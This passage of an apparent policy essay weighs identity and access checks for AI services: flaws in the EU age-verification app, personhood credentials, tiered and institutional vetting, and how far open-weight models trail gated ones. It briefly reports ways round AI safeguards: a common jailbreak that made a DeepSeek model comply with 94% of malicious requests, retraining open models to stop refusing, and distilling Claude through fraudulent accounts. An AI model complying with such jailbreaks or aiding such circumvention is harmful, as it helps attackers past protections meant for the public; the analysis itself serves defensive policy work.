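Security researchers found serious faults within hours of the April launch. Paul Moore, a British security consultant, showed that the app left sensitive data unprotected on the phone. Anyone holding the phone could reset the limit on PIN attempts by editing a simple file, and could switch off the fingerprint check, according to heise's *EU age verification app*. The Commission said he had tested an outdated demonstration version, but researchers denied this. The Commission later said that the "final version" online was still a demonstration.

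Programmers can fix those faults, but Moore's attacks in July, described in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, are harder to prevent. He first wrote a browser extension that imitated the app with the document check removed. When a user enrols by passport, the app reads the document on the phone and sends the issuer no personal details. This avoids the kind of data store that exposed 70,000 Discord users, but the issuer has to trust software on a device the user controls. The phone's operating system can confirm that the app is genuine, but the EU's template leaves it to each country to add that test. Adding it properly should make this attack much harder, though Moore says the attack would still work.

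His second extension forwarded the QR code from a website to another phone, which returned a genuine proof within seconds. An adult could run such a phone as a service for teenagers, and the privacy protections for honest users would also hide that adult. Proofs come in batches of 30, so letting in 1,000 teenagers once each would take 34 batches. An issuer could stop this by limiting how many batches one adult receives, but it would then have to record who had received them, and the designers chose not to require permanent records.

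Someone can also pass the check on a borrowed phone, without an extension. The cryptologist Olivier Blazy told heise that his nephew could take his phone, unlock the app and use it to pass an age check. The specification describes shared phones as a risk and suggests a separate PIN. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's age verification fix creates more problems than it solves* notes that a VPN avoids the check altogether.

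The Commission replied that it also relies on parents, and that the app is meant to prevent unintended exposure. Margot James had defended Britain's abandoned scheme in the same way. That defence doesn't help an AI company trying to keep out someone who wants instructions for an attack, because that person is deliberately trying to get access. Moore expects the app's failures to lead governments to demand full identification instead.

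### Personhood credentials

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a credential that would prove even less than an age. It would show only that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The 32 researchers, including Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who later analysed the order against Fable 5, were worried that AI would soon let one person run thousands of convincing fake accounts.

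The proposal has two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and each service sees the holder under a different pseudonym, which nobody can link to the holder's pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the services and the issuer share their records. One way to do this is to calculate

pseudonym = hash(secret number in the credential, name of the service)

where the hash is the kind of scrambling that AgeID used for logins. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at one service, so the service can ban them or limit them to one account. At another service the result is different. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing the secret number.

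For an AI company, this would serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's limit of one account per person, without the company receiving a passport. The company could still compare accounts to find coordinated abuse, as Anthropic did, but it could no longer give the police a name.

A personhood credential does not show who is currently using it. Someone who lends one to a stranger gives up their own place at that service, which deters anyone who wants to use the service themselves. But a labourer in Tajikistan who has no use for Claude loses nothing by selling his place. He could also sell his place at fifty other services, and none would notice because he has a different pseudonym at each. Adler and colleagues recognise that people may transfer their credentials or have them stolen, and discuss expiry dates and repeated checks of the holder as partial remedies. Repeated face checks would make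 lending harder, but a paid accomplice can take those too.

The limit also applies to each issuer separately. If a service accepts five issuers that do not compare lists, one person can open five accounts, and a reseller who needs 24,000 accounts needs only 4,800 people. A single worldwide issuer would solve that problem but could also shut anyone out of much of the internet. The proposal favors several issuers, which seems right, since a few extra accounts per person matter less than giving one issuer that power.

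### Checking only the risky requests

Age and personhood credentials reduce what a check reveals, while tiered access reduces the number of people who are checked. If a service has a million users and 1% of them want a restricted function, it would check 10,000 people instead of a million. At the 11% failure rate that follows from NIST's error limits, 1,100 honest users would fail the first attempt instead of 110,000.

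The stronger argument is that attackers and defenders can word their requests identically. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a company looking only at the text therefore has to guess, so it refuses some honest users and helps some dishonest ones. He proposes that companies answer such requests only for verified users. Nobody has tested this conceptual framework at scale, and the title overstates what verification can do, since verification shows who is asking but only indirectly why.

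*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes three levels of access to AI tools for hacking. Developers would promote low-risk tools, manage access to more dangerous ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. At every level they would put defenders first, including those with little money, such as the staff of a small hospital. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is close to the middle level.

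Vetting for biology has focused on institutions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme for life science customers working in areas such as biodefence, and said it would consider their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Checking these controls makes more sense than relying on a passport, because a laboratory with locked freezers and a safety officer has other people who might notice misuse.

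However, vetting cannot exclude a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute. He died before prosecutors could charge him. Any vetting scheme would have approved him for the highest level.

### Who vouches for a lone researcher

An independent security researcher has no employer to confirm what the work is for, and someone in a poor country may not even have an identity document. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

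The EU's design partly addresses the need for a document by letting people without a digital identity go to a bank, a notary or a citizens' office, where an official checks them and gives them a code that the app exchanges for proof of age. NIST's rules similarly let someone who knows the applicant vouch for them. But both methods establish a person's identity or age, and a company that sells hacking tools wants to know how the buyer will use the tools.

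Security researchers can at least point to their work, because software makers publicly credit people who report flaws, and companies that pay rewards for such reports keep records of who earned them. An AI company could accept, say, five confirmed reports in place of an employer's letter. A self-taught researcher in Lagos would then qualify on the same terms as one in London. This would not help beginners, who need the tools to find flaws in the first place. A lower tier of access with closer monitoring would suit them better than a refusal.

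Biology has no equivalent, but the lone applicant also loses less, because most of the knowledge that companies restrict is useful only to someone with a laboratory. Legitimate laboratories handling dangerous microbes normally belong to an institution. The harder case is a real laboratory in a country whose regulators an American company doesn't know. A national academy of sciences or a regional health agency could vouch for it, if AI companies agreed in advance which bodies to trust. The companies could hold these bodies responsible by withdrawing the right to vouch after a serious abuse. That risk would lead the bodies to favour people they already know, so the rule would need to allow for honest mistakes.

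So far the companies decide most of this themselves. Hurel's complaint that outsiders cannot see the criteria or appeal a refusal applies most strongly to people with nobody to speak for them.

### How far open-weight models trail

A refused user can turn to an open-weight model. Its maker cannot ban users, read their requests or withdraw the model, and someone with modest skills can retrain it to stop refusing. Open-weight models therefore raise displacement in the formula for users actually excluded, and displacement approaches 100% as open models catch up with the gated ones.

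Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has made the most useful estimates of the delay. In November 2024 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable working range, but none of these estimates covers models released later in 2026.

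An average over many tests can also hide a wider gap on dangerous tasks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, against American ones. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Safeguards differed much more. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

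On some tasks there is no gap. Kimi K2.7 found the flaws at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, but several other models did too, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

Running a large open model is fairly cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up some 500 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total and cost $16 an hour to rent, at $2 an hour for each chip. They amount to about 1% of the capacity at which the November 2026 export rule applies, so customer checks for large buyers of compute would not cover such a user.

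### What a few months are worth

Older open models already write well enough for mass-produced spam and fake comments, so checks on the newest models will not stop them, though limiting how many accounts a person can open on a social network might.

A few months' delay can help most against hacking, because defenders who get a stronger model first can find and fix software flaws before attackers have a model that finds them. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 60 days, they will have repaired about 65% after three months and about 91% after seven. If nobody makes repairs during that time, restricting access to the model only delays the same attacks.

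Slow vetting also shortens the head start that defenders have before open-weight models catch up. If approval takes three weeks and the head start is three months, an approved defender loses almost a quarter of it. Small organisations would lose more because they usually take longest to produce the paperwork. They are often also the slowest to repair their systems, so a scheme that reaches only large companies may leave the easiest targets unprotected when the open models catch up.

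Biology is different because the danger depends on a fixed level of ability. Once an open model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it remains dangerous however far the best gated models have moved ahead, and nobody can recall it. Vaccines, disease surveillance and stricter screening of DNA orders usually take years to put in place, so a delay of three to seven months gives defenders only a small part of the time they need. Supporters of a gate can fairly reply that the harm could be so great that even a short delay is worthwhile, and that nobody can misuse such a model before it is released.

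The case against identity checks is strongest when they cover ordinary uses. Every lawful user has to go through them from the first day, but their benefit shrinks each month as open models catch up. A refused researcher who moves to an open model also leaves behind the monitoring that might have caught someone dangerous. If excluded governments turn to open models, as Hurel expects, their money could also help narrow the gap between open and closed models.

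Account checks are more useful the further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and they may also lengthen that lag. At least one of the laboratories that distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts, Moonshot, publishes model weights. If identity checks slowed such copying, they would delay the open models that make the checks less useful. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the open models' progress comes from copying, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

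The makers of open models can also reduce the danger. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the request, and they were far smaller than the leading open models. If the method works on models that large, it would protect against people whom no identity check can reach, but it depends on developers in several countries choosing to use it.
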